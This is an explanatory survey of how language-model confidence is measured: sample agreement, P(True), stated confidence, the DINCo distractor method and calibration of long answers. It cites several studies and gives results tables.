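When pretrained models reason through GSM8K problems, they make different mistakes in different samples. Suppose each sample is right 60% of the time and the wrong answers are scattered. The right answer then wins the vote on nearly every question, with only about 60% agreement. This agreement rate is a good estimate of a single sample's accuracy, but it is much lower than the majority answer's accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always correct but often led by a small margin.

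GPT-4.1 mini, by contrast, started out overconfident on GPQA, with agreement of 0.80 and majority accuracy of 0.52. With chain-of-thought, agreement barely changed, at 0.79, while accuracy rose to 0.58, narrowing the gap from 0.28 to 0.21. In both cases, reasoning raised majority accuracy relative to agreement, which makes a calibrated model underconfident and an overconfident model better calibrated. Xie and colleagues saw a similar effect in their reward-trained model, whose ECE fell because its accuracy rose, although its confidence scores ranked answers no better.

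Agreement was still poorly calibrated with chain-of-thought in Ding's result, with an ECE of 0.22. Chain-of-thought had a modest effect on ranking. The correlation between agreement and correctness rose from 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA, a borderline result, and barely changed on AIME.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Course participants gave GPQA questions to GPT-4.1, and on 28% of the questions, everyone who tried the question got a confidently wrong result. A result counted as confidently wrong if there was at least 80% agreement among samples and no more than 30% of them were correct. Some of these results may be due to faults in the test, as Ding found a few questions that looked ambiguous or had doubtful answer keys.

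Zhang and colleagues tested how far a fixed preference could explain such errors. For each question, they used some runs to estimate how often the model chose each wrong answer, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. They compared the agreement in the simulated wrong majorities with the agreement in a held-out run. For instance, if a model picks the wrong option C in 85% of its other samples, independent votes will also agree on C about 85% of the time. If the simulated and held-out agreement match, the preference is enough to explain the agreement.

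They ran this test on five open models from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 families, with four runs of 32 samples per question on GPQA and AIME. The simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. For Ding's GPT-4.1 data, it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA but only 59% to 78% on AIME. The shortfall may come from the course participants' different prompts, which could have shifted the model's preferences between runs. The test doesn't identify the source of a preference, which could be a misconception in the training text, a tempting shortcut or a flaw in the question.

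A stable preference also helps explain why the benefit of extra samples levels off. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that extra samples can't correct the underlying miscalibration.

On multiple-choice questions, samples can agree partly because the model favors a position in the list. Ding shuffled the options for 48 GPQA questions and sampled GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini again. Mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though the sample was small and mini's uncertainty ranges overlapped. The majority answer kept the same content in every order on only 35% of questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose option D about 15% or 16% of the time, whatever it contained, rather than the 25% expected from an even spread. Fifty samples with the options in one order can therefore agree on an answer that the model would not choose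 in another order. Shuffling the options between samples would reveal this without requiring more samples.

Repeated errors also limit majority voting. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote over 64 samples will almost always be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, even though it slightly raised average accuracy for both.

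High agreement didn't reliably mean a correct answer. When at least 75% of samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama's figure was slightly below its 30.4% accuracy in the lowest agreement group. Bahuguna treats this as an unexplained failure, but Llama's high-agreement group had only 35 questions, so the small difference could easily be chance. Llama was also barely better than random guessing on this test, so there was little knowledge for agreement to reflect.

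Larger models don't necessarily make fewer self-consistent errors, which Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define in *Too Consistent to Detect* as wrong answers that keep the same meaning in all 15 samples and in the model's single most likely reply. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. As the models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Checking whether samples agree therefore misses a greater share of the larger models' errors.

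Tan and colleagues also measured how well semantic entropy separated right answers from each kind of error. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores for self-consistent errors follow almost directly from the definition. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, that answer has the highest possible agreement, so a right answer can match its agreement but not exceed it.

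### Evidence from newer models

Newer models still make these errors, although most of the tests are small. Ding sampled three Claude models ten times each on 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average agreement, at 0.94, but its majority answer was correct on 58% of the questions, against 63% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, Opus was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet 20%. As with GPT-4.1, the most consistent model in the family didn't have the most reliable agreement.

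On easier questions, a high-agreement answer is much more likely to be right, but a large share of the remaining errors can still be ones the model repeats. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 TriviaQA questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. Both models got over 90% right. For each answer, the team drew three more samples and counted how many matched it. All three repeated the mistake in two of Sonnet's eight errors and four of DeepSeek's nine. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.790 for Sonnet and 0.765 for DeepSeek, well below the scores for stated confidence and P(True). The test put agreement at a disadvantage because three samples allow only four possible scores, and the team compared wording after simple normalization instead of grouping answers by meaning. The AUROCs are also imprecise because there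 were so few errors.

Bahuguna describes related results from a different Zhang and colleagues (2026), who tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. They reworded each question without changing its meaning, instead of resampling the same wording. The models answered about 90% of the questions correctly, but 60% of their errors had a consistency of at least 0.8 across wordings, so rewording alone would not have exposed most of the errors. The models gave roughly six confidently wrong answers per hundred questions, far fewer than GPT-4.1 gave on GPQA.

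A second model can be used to check the first, but the two models' errors may not be independent. Ding compared the answers of GPT-4.1 and the three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Their general preferences for certain letters would alone have produced a match only 31% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions they both missed, which is also more than those preferences would explain. GPT-4.1 and Opus did so on six of 12, which could be chance. All four models were marked wrong on six questions, and some of those six may have had faulty answer keys.

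Tan and colleagues found much less overlap: Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The two figures measure different things. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had only three wrong options, which makes matching errors more likely. Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the larger Llama model may have answered correctly, and the wrong answers weren't limited to a fixed set of options. A second model can therefore catch many repeated errors on open questions, but agreement between two models on a hard multiple-choice question is weaker evidence of correctness than it appears.

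### Saving samples and comparing signals

Agreement can still save money on sampling when it is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus. The rule used an average of 19.8 samples per question, 60% fewer than the full 50, and the majority answers had the same error rate. For GPT-4.1 mini with chain-of-thought, it used 82% fewer. The rule works because it only has to predict which answer would win the full vote, even if that answer is wrong.

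Using agreement to choose between models worked less well. Ding simulated a system that sent questions with low agreement from cheaper models to more expensive ones, ending with GPT-4.1. Its accuracy on GPQA peaked at 36%, whereas using GPT-4.1 mini for every question gave 40%. The system sent its hardest questions to a model that was more consistent but no more accurate.

Ding also compared agreement with two forms of self-evaluation for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.57) for agreement, 0.21 (−0.10 to 0.49) for stated confidence and 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.45) for P(True). The intervals are very wide because there were so few questions, and the software could read a stated confidence for only 39 of them. These results can't establish which signal is best, and Meyer and colleagues found the opposite pattern on easier questions.

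A potential advantage of self-evaluation is that it can give a low score to an answer that every sample repeats. On the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues collected, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, depending on the model and dataset. That is far from reliable, but it was higher than semantic entropy's AUROC in seven of the eight comparisons.

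## Asking the model to judge its own answer

Self-evaluation usually costs only one short extra reply, whereas measuring agreement takes several full ones.

### Two ways to ask

For P(True), the user shows the model a question and a proposed answer, and ends the prompt at the point where the verdict should come:

> Question: Which planet has the most known moons?
> Proposed answer: Saturn
> Is this answer (A) True or (B) False?
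> Verdict:

The software then reads the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. If they are 0.72 and 0.08, with the rest spread over other tokens, P(True) is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. This requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. A user without them can ask the model the same question ten times and count how often it answers "A", but this takes more computation and gives a coarser score.

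Stated confidence can be read from the model's text alone. A typical prompt asks for the best answer and the probability, from 0% to 100%, that it is correct, and the model might write "Saturn, 95%". The user can also ask for the confidence after the model has answered. The model can choose from a list of phrases instead of giving a number. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten phrases, from "No chance" for probabilities below 0.1 to "Almost certain" for those above 0.9.

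Neither form requires grouping answers by meaning, because the model judges what the answer claims, however it is worded.

### P(True) in pretrained models

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models judged their own answers on five kinds of task: trivia questions, arithmetic, GSM8K math problems, filling in the last word of a passage, and writing short programs.

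The largest model was good at judging answers written by people. When it saw either the right option or a random wrong one from a large collection of multiple-choice tests, its P(True) was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The model had more trouble judging its own answers. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding 20 examples of judged answers made it reasonably well calibrated but improved discrimination much less, so the examples apparently taught the model more about how to use the scale than how to spot errors.

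Discrimination improved more when the model first saw five of its own samples. In one example, the model is asked who the third US president was. Its samples name Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and it must judge whether "James Monroe" is correct. Seeing the samples helped considerably on short answers but less on programs and written math solutions. Part of the gain may come from agreement among the samples, since the model sees the same answers that a vote would count.

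Larger models were better judges in almost every test. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were more accurate than answers in general, and this gap also widened with model size, which suggests that checking improved faster than answering. But answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. A model's own mistakes are ones it considered probable enough to generate, so they are likely to be among the hardest for it to catch.

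### Stated confidence in chat models

By 2023, the most widely used models were post-trained, and many of them returned only text. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such models could write down well-calibrated confidence scores. It used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The table gives the ECE for GPT-3.5-turbo.

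| Confidence score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated by sampling | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated number, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated number, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Phrase, with values from a survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, with values fitted to marked answers | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

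Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, helped most on the two harder sets. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. To convert the phrases to probabilities, they first used values that 123 people had given in a survey. They then replaced these with the model's accuracy when it used each phrase, which requires a set of marked answers.

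Asking for a stated confidence, rather than measuring agreement between samples, mainly improved calibration. The two methods ranked answers about equally well, with a single stated number scoring 0.879 on TriviaQA and 0.744 on SciQ, compared with 0.869 and 0.752 for agreement. The poor result for P(True) is consistent with Kadavath and colleagues' findings, because Tian and colleagues used a post-trained model, put no examples in the prompt and had to estimate the probability from samples. GPT-4's stated confidences were also better calibrated than its agreement scores, but the results for Llama 2 were mixed.

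Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They tested five models on eight datasets, mostly of reasoning problems. The models usually stated confidences between 80% and 100% in multiples of five, much as people tend to. GPT-4 did best, but its average AUROC was only 0.627, and GPT-3.5's was 0.551. When GPT-4 used chain-of-thought on GSM8K, it gave 100% confidence for every answer and got 93.6% of them right. Its ECE was a low 0.064, but the scores couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones because they were all the same.

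Xiong and colleagues' comparison on GPT-3.5 helps reconcile the two studies. Averaged over five datasets, stated confidence with several guesses had an ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.652, while agreement among five samples had an ECE of 0.187 and an AUROC of 0.730. Listing several guesses gave about the same calibration as agreement with less computation, but ranked the answers less well. The difference was largest in arithmetic. On GSM8K, agreement had an AUROC of 0.927, while a single stated confidence after chain-of-thought had 0.548.

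### What has changed since 2023

Stated confidence is still nearly useless in many small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters claimed near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

P(True) has also been better calibrated than stated confidence in some tests. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the two on six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The models judged all four options for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In the usual chat format, P(True) had a lower ECE than a stated percentage for all six post-trained models, ranging from 0.11 to 0.65, compared with 0.41 to 0.71 for the percentage. The pretrained versions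 had a much lower ECE with P(True), from 0.02 to 0.19, so post-training harmed self-evaluation as well as agreement.

These ECEs are high partly because three of every four options were wrong, which penalizes any model that tends to give high confidence. They don't measure calibration on the answers the models would choose themselves. The strongest recent models may also do better. In the small trivia test of Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash described earlier, both forms of self-evaluation ranked answers better than agreement did. The best method therefore depends on the model and the questions, and rankings from 2023 are a poor guide for 2026 models.

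### Favoring its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues noted that their pretrained models had no explicit way to distinguish text they had generated from other text. In chat models, the chat format labels which text came from the user and which from the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this label changes the model's judgement.

Each model received an MMLU question and one of its four options. The option appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The model then gave its confidence that the option was correct as P(True), a percentage or a phrase. All six models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, and a smaller test of GPT-5.2 gave the same result.

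| Form of self-evaluation | Rise in confidence, six open models | Rise in confidence, GPT-5.2 | Rise in ECE, six open models | Rise in ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points | 0.098 | 0.077 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points | 0.179 | 0.087 |
| Stated phrase | 26.8 points | 22.2 points | 0.261 | 0.113 |

The size of the rise varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 35.4 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 but only 1.5 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, since it should make a model more confident in the user's answers.

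The models hadn't written most of these "own" answers. The team placed each option in the model's turn, including options it would never have picked, so the experiment separates the effect of presenting an answer as the model's own from the effect of the model having produced it. The wording also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, which may account for some of the gap.

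Their fix is to paste the model's answer into a new user message before asking for a confidence score. This takes almost no extra work and no retraining. Xiong and colleagues had earlier tried asking for the score in a separate chat, which gave the most consistent improvement of the prompts they tested on GPT-4.

This should make scores less inflated, but it may not make them better at finding errors. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration and Brier scores, not AUROC, and they saw the extra confidence on both right and wrong answers. Because three-quarters of the options were wrong, almost any general reduction in confidence would have improved the ECE. But the bias also appeared on tasks without listed options. On GSM8K, presenting the answer as the model's own raised the ECE of P(True) by an average of 0.142, although the increases for the larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were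 close to zero.

Relabeling also can't remove the problem Kadavath and colleagues described. If a model answered wrongly because of something it learned in training, the answer may look just as plausible to the model when it is labeled as a user's.

### Discounting confidence in rival answers

Only one of the four options in an MMLU question is right, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the total averaged 198% to 315% when the options were presented as the model's own answers and 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's, depending on the form of self-evaluation. Presenting the answers as the user's therefore still left a good deal of overconfidence.

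DINCo, or Distractor-Normalized Coherence, uses this excess to correct the score. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) starts from the idea that putting a claim in the prompt raises a model's confidence in it more when the model has little information about the subject. A model with little information about Kang Ji-hwan, for example, might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

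In a preliminary test with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the total confidence over competing answers tended to be higher when the model's answer was wrong. DINCo therefore has the model invent rival answers, called distractors, and judge each one in a separate prompt. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total:

discounted confidence = c₀ ÷ max(1, c₀ + Σ cᵢuᵢvᵢ)

Here c₀ is the confidence in the original answer and cᵢ is the confidence in rival answer i. The weight uᵢ is small if other rivals have the same meaning, and vᵢ is small if the rival doesn't contradict the original answer. An entailment classifier, like the one used to form semantic clusters, supplies both weights.

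Suppose the model gives a confidence of 0.9 to Saturn, 0.6 to Jupiter and 0.6 to "the largest planet". The last two are the same answer, so each gets half weight and together they add 0.6. The total is 1.5, and the confidence in Saturn falls to 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. An alternative such as "the sixth planet from the Sun" would add almost nothing, because it also means Saturn. If the total is below 1, the original confidence does not change.

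The model has to judge each rival answer separately. If it sees them all together, it can use arithmetic to make its confidence scores add up to 100%, which hides how readily it would have accepted each answer alone. Removing the weights also made calibration worse, raising the ECE of the discounted score for Qwen3-8B from 0.171 to 0.358.

The full method averages the discounted confidence with agreement among five samples. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested it on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models.

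| Score | GPT-4.1 ECE | GPT-4.1 AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| Discounted P(True) | 0.164 | 0.729 | 0.105 | 0.662 |
| DINCo | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |
| DINCo, text only | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |

For GPT-4.1, discounting alone removed most of P(True)'s calibration error and improved how well it ranked answers. The text-only version, which asks the model to list the rival answers and uses stated percentages, was still fairly well calibrated but ranked answers worse than plain agreement between samples did. On these questions, a user who can't see token probabilities and mainly wants to find errors would have done better using that agreement.

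DINCo also corrects little when a model is highly confident in one wrong answer. If the model assigns 0.95 to a misconception and almost nothing to every rival answer, the total stays below 1 and the score remains 0.95. The method detects confidence spread over contradictory claims, which is more typical of missing knowledge than of consistent confidence in one false claim.

### Reasoning before stating a confidence

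Reasoning lets a model consider rival answers within a single reply. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested whether this improves stated confidence. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, on 270 questions about facts and mathematics. To vary how much it wrote before answering, they cut the reasoning short or added "Wait," whenever it would have stopped too soon.

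With no reasoning, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

The factual questions give the clearest evidence because reasoning hardly changed accuracy there. About 200 tokens of reasoning raised it from 51% to 53%, while the AUROC of the stated confidence rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Semantic entropy from ten short samples used a similar number of tokens in total and reached 0.89. On math, with the same budget, stated confidence reached 0.73 and semantic entropy 0.86, but reasoning also roughly doubled accuracy, from 27% to 56%. If stated confidence needs this much reasoning to work, it loses much of its advantage in compute.

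Podolak and Verma then gave only the reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers in DeepSeek's reasoning and estimated how likely each was to be the final one. They used the entropy of those estimates as an uncertainty score. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence.

### Is self-evaluation a form of internal sampling?

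Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden measure of confidence to report. They argue that it must first write out several possible answers, and that its stated confidence then summarizes how much those answers vary. If so, self-evaluation after reasoning is a kind of sampling within one reply.

The second model's success supports this only in part. The two models were about equally good at finding errors, but their scores had a rank correlation of 0.57, so they often differed on particular answers. DeepSeek was also prompted to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned. In one published example, it writes that its confidence is high, which a reader could pick up without comparing any alternatives. Even with no reasoning, the AUROC on factual questions was 0.66, so the model had some usable signal before it wrote out any alternatives.

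Studies of models' internal workings point more directly to a stored signal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that models form a representation of confidence while answering, before any request for it. They store it just after the answer and mostly retrieve it from there when they state a number. This held for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The representation also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not, so it reflects more than the answer's fluency. The paper does not rule out other mechanisms in settings it didn't test.

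*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* similarly describes the problem with small models as a "readout failure", in which information about whether an answer is right doesn't reach the text. The spread of the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than their written confidences did.

Kadavath and colleagues had earlier evidence that a model can estimate its chances of being right before it answers. They trained their 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from a trivia question alone, whether most of its sampled answers would be right. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.624 on GSM8K without further training. Training may have created some of this ability, and much of it may be a sense of which questions are hard for any model. On questions that only one of two models with different training data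 got right, each model scored its own successes only about six points higher than the other's successes.

Another result from Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggests that judging is not just sampling in another form. They had Qwen3-8B judge ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The answer it was most likely to write matched the one it rated most likely to be correct on only 592 questions. If its judgements only reflected how often it would give each answer, the two should nearly always have matched.

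These results suggest that models contain information about whether an answer is right, and that this information partly differs from what sampling reveals. They also suggest that many models' judgments of their own answers reflect it poorly unless the models reason first. Reasoning probably both brings out this information and adds new evidence by raising alternatives. The DeepSeek experiment can't separate the two effects, and it tested only one model.

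### Hedges in ordinary writing

Models also express doubt without being asked for a score, with phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely that". People and models may attach different probabilities to these phrases, but a model's hedges could still be useful if it applied each one consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency across 11 datasets in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

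They prompted the models to hedge when uncertain, with at most one hedge per sentence. For each sentence, they sampled more replies to the same question and had another model count how many contradicted it. If three of ten replies contradicted the sentence, its agreement score was 0.7. The value of a phrase such as "I think", for one model on one dataset, was the average score of the sentences containing it. Sentences without a hedge formed a separate category.

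Within a dataset, these values predicted the agreement behind new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16. When Liu and Cohan applied them to a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. A phrase that signals 80% agreement on one kind of question may therefore signal much less on another. The values of different phrases were also close together, even though agreement on individual sentences ranged from 0 to 1.

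Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but this was largely because unhedged sentences had a consistent place in the order. Without unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A prompt telling the models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty made the phrases even less distinct.

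Liu and Cohan compared hedges with agreement rather than correctness, so a model that confidently repeats a mistake could pass their test by leaving out the hedge. A hedge is a rough sign of doubt, but readers can't reliably infer much from whether the model chose "probably" or "I think". Assigning each phrase a probability from marked answers, as Tian and colleagues did, can make hedges more useful, but the values need rechecking whenever the type of question changes.

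## Scoring confidence in long, partly correct answers

A confidence of 80% has a clear meaning for a short answer such as "Saturn", which is either right or wrong. For an answer of several paragraphs, it could mean an 80% chance that everything in it is right, or near certainty that 80% of it is right, in which case the answer almost certainly contains an error.

*Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removed this ambiguity by replacing the single score with a distribution over six levels of correctness, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The model's confidence is six probabilities that add up to 1, such as a 30% chance that the answer is 0.8 correct and a 70% chance that it is fully correct.

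Suppose a model writes a biography containing five claims. Four of them reappear whenever it writes about that person, and the fifth is different each time. Each of the other samples supports 80% of the biography, so all the confidence goes to a correctness level of 0.8. The model also writes five claims about a song, which are all right if it has identified the song and all wrong otherwise. If eight of ten other samples describe the same song, level 1 gets a probability of 0.8 and level 0 gets 0.2. Both answers have an average confidence of 0.8, but the reader should look for one wrong detail in the biography and check whether the model identified the right song.

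### The datasets and the marks

Huang and colleagues tested five models that are now old: two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 13B and GPT-3.5-turbo. They used 500 questions from each of three datasets and 100 news articles from a fourth.

| Dataset | Task | Unit for comparing two answers | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Explain the answers to an ambiguous factual question | Sentences that make factual claims | GPT-4, three times |
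| QAMPARI | List the entities that fit a description, 13 on average | Named entities | Match with a reference list |
| ELI5 | Answer a question from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" | Whole answer | GPT-4, three times |
| CNN/DailyMail | Summarize a news article | Sentences | GPT-4, once |

GPT-4 graded each answer from 0 to 5, and the team divided the grade by five. On ASQA, a 5 meant a complete and accurate answer, a 4 allowed a minor error or oversight, and a 2 meant that about half the facts were accurate. Repeating the grading also produced a distribution of grades, which reflects how judges can disagree about a long answer. A grade of 0.8 is therefore a judgement of quality, including relevance, and doesn't mean that exactly 80% of the facts are true.

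Three people also scored 75 answers each from ASQA and ELI5. GPT-4's scores correlated with theirs at 0.762 on ASQA and 0.715 on ELI5. Automatic measures that search an answer for the reference facts correlated less, at 0.478 and 0.429. For the summaries, the team relied on earlier research instead of repeating this check.

QAMPARI needed no judge because its answers are lists. One model named seven places when asked for the cities and municipalities in the Philippine province of Basilan. Five matched the reference list, giving a precision of 5/7, or 0.714. The other two were "Isabela", which the list had as "Isabela City", and "Basilan", which is the province itself. The scoring rule gives full recall to any answer with at least five correct items, so recall was 1. The mark is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which was 2 × 0.714 × 1/(0.714 + 1), or 0.833.

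### Comparing an answer with other samples

The first of the team's two methods, pairwise self-consistency, has the model answer each question ten times. The software scores the first answer by comparing it with each of the other nine. The share of comparisons that round to each level becomes the confidence at that level.

Short answers can go into semantic clusters, but two long answers rarely mean exactly the same thing, so the method needs a measure of partial similarity. Huang and colleagues tried four:

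- **Whole answer.** GPT-3.5-turbo reads both answers and rates their similarity from 0 to 5, considering content, format and organization.
- **Sentences.** GPT-3.5-turbo checks whether each sentence of the first answer has a counterpart in the other. The score is the share that do, so a filler sentence counts as much as an important one.
- **Claims.** A small classifier first picks out the sentences that make factual claims, and GPT-3.5-turbo then looks for only those in the other answer.
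- **Named entities.** The software calculates what share of the people, places and other named things in the first answer also appear in the other.

For the Basilan question, one of the other replies contained five of the seven places, giving a similarity of 0.714, and another contained four, giving 0.571. Of the nine comparisons, one rounded to 0.6, seven to 0.8 and one to 1. The average similarity before rounding was 0.762, fairly close to the mark of 0.833.

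The resulting distribution can answer more than one question. Take ten comparisons instead of nine, to keep the numbers round, and suppose that five score 1.0, three score 0.8 and two score 0.4. The expected score is:

0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.82

The confidence that the answer is at least 0.8 correct is 0.5 + 0.3, or 80%. A user can rank answers by their expected scores, or use this confidence to decide whether an answer is likely enough to meet a required standard.

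An answer's similarity to other samples can understate or overstate its correctness. When asked for the municipalities in Tarlac province, a model correctly named ten, but its confidence was only 0.511 because its other replies left some out and the method counts omissions as disagreement. Long answers, like short ones, can also get high confidence when a model repeats the same error across samples. When asked for notable mailing list software, a model kept listing marketing services such as Mailchimp, while the reference list had programs such as GNU Mailman. The answer was marked zero despite a confidence of 0.978.

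### Grading the same answer ten times

The team's other method, continuous self-evaluation, shows the model its own answer and the grading criteria and asks it ten times for a grade from 0 to 5. If it gives six 4s and four 5s, the confidence is 0.6 at level 0.8 and 0.4 at level 1. The prompt closely follows the one for GPT-4 but leaves out the reference answer.

When the model grades its own answer, its confidence is on the same scale as GPT-4's marks. Similarity scores lack this advantage, since two answers that share 80% of their claims don't necessarily deserve 4 out of 5. The advantage disappears on QAMPARI, where the model awards up to three points for accuracy and two for completeness, but the actual mark comes from comparing the answer with the reference list.

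### Measuring calibration across levels

Huang and colleagues compared the confidence and correctness distributions with three measures. The first, ECE-M, extends ECE to several levels. For each level, the tester computes an ordinary ECE for the event that an answer is exactly that correct. The results then go into a weighted average:

ECE-M = Σ (share of answers at the level) × (ECE at the level)

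A useless confidence score can still get a fairly good ECE-M. One of the team's baselines used the probability of the exact wording, which is tiny for any long answer, so nearly all the confidence went to level 0. Suppose the true marks are spread evenly over the six levels. The gap is then 5/6 at level 0, where the confidence is 1 and the true share is 1/6, and 1/6 at each of the other five levels. The average gap is 10/36, or 0.278. On ASQA, the baseline's ECE-M was 0.282, better than several of the other methods, although it carried almost no information about which answers were good. Its ECE-M was much worse, at 0.772, on CNN/DailyMail, where most summaries earned about 0.8.

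ECE-M also ignores the distance between levels. If an answer deserves a 1, confidence placed on 0.8 and confidence placed on 0 count as equally wrong. The second measure, correlation, compensates for this by comparing expected confidence with the expected mark across all answers in a dataset. The wording baseline had a correlation of 0.007 on ASQA.

The third measure, selective F1, tests how well the system selects answers that meet a set standard. The system accepts an answer if its confidence that the answer meets the standard is above a cutoff. The standard was 0.4 on QAMPARI and 0.8 on the other datasets, and the team chose the cutoff using separate questions. Suppose 40 of 100 answers meet the standard, and the system accepts 50 answers, including 30 of those 40. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67.

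A strong model can get a high F1 even if its confidence scores don't show which answers are good. If 85% of its answers meet the standard, accepting all of them gives a precision of 0.85, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.92. Correlation is the best of the three measures for judging whether a confidence score separates better answers from worse ones, and by that measure agreement beat self-evaluation on the two factoid datasets.

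The same accept-or-decline rule can save money. The team used Llama 2 13B for questions where its confidence score for meeting the standard was high and sent the rest to GPT-4. For a given number of GPT-4 calls, routing by agreement generally produced more good answers than routing by the other confidence scores or at random. Ding's similar system failed on GPQA because its expensive model was hardly more accurate than its cheaper one.

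### Training on answers and on grades

Huang and colleagues also tried to improve both scores by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B on ASQA. They trained one version on 4,353 questions with reference answers, and another on 1,800 grading examples in which GPT-4 had scored answers from five models and explained each score. They trained a third version on both sets.

| Training data | Self-evaluation: correlation | Self-evaluation: ECE-M | Agreement: correlation | Agreement: ECE-M | Average mark |
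|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.181 | 0.303 | 0.480 | 0.159 | 0.513 |
| Grades | 0.136 | 0.324 | 0.469 | 0.136 | 0.492 |
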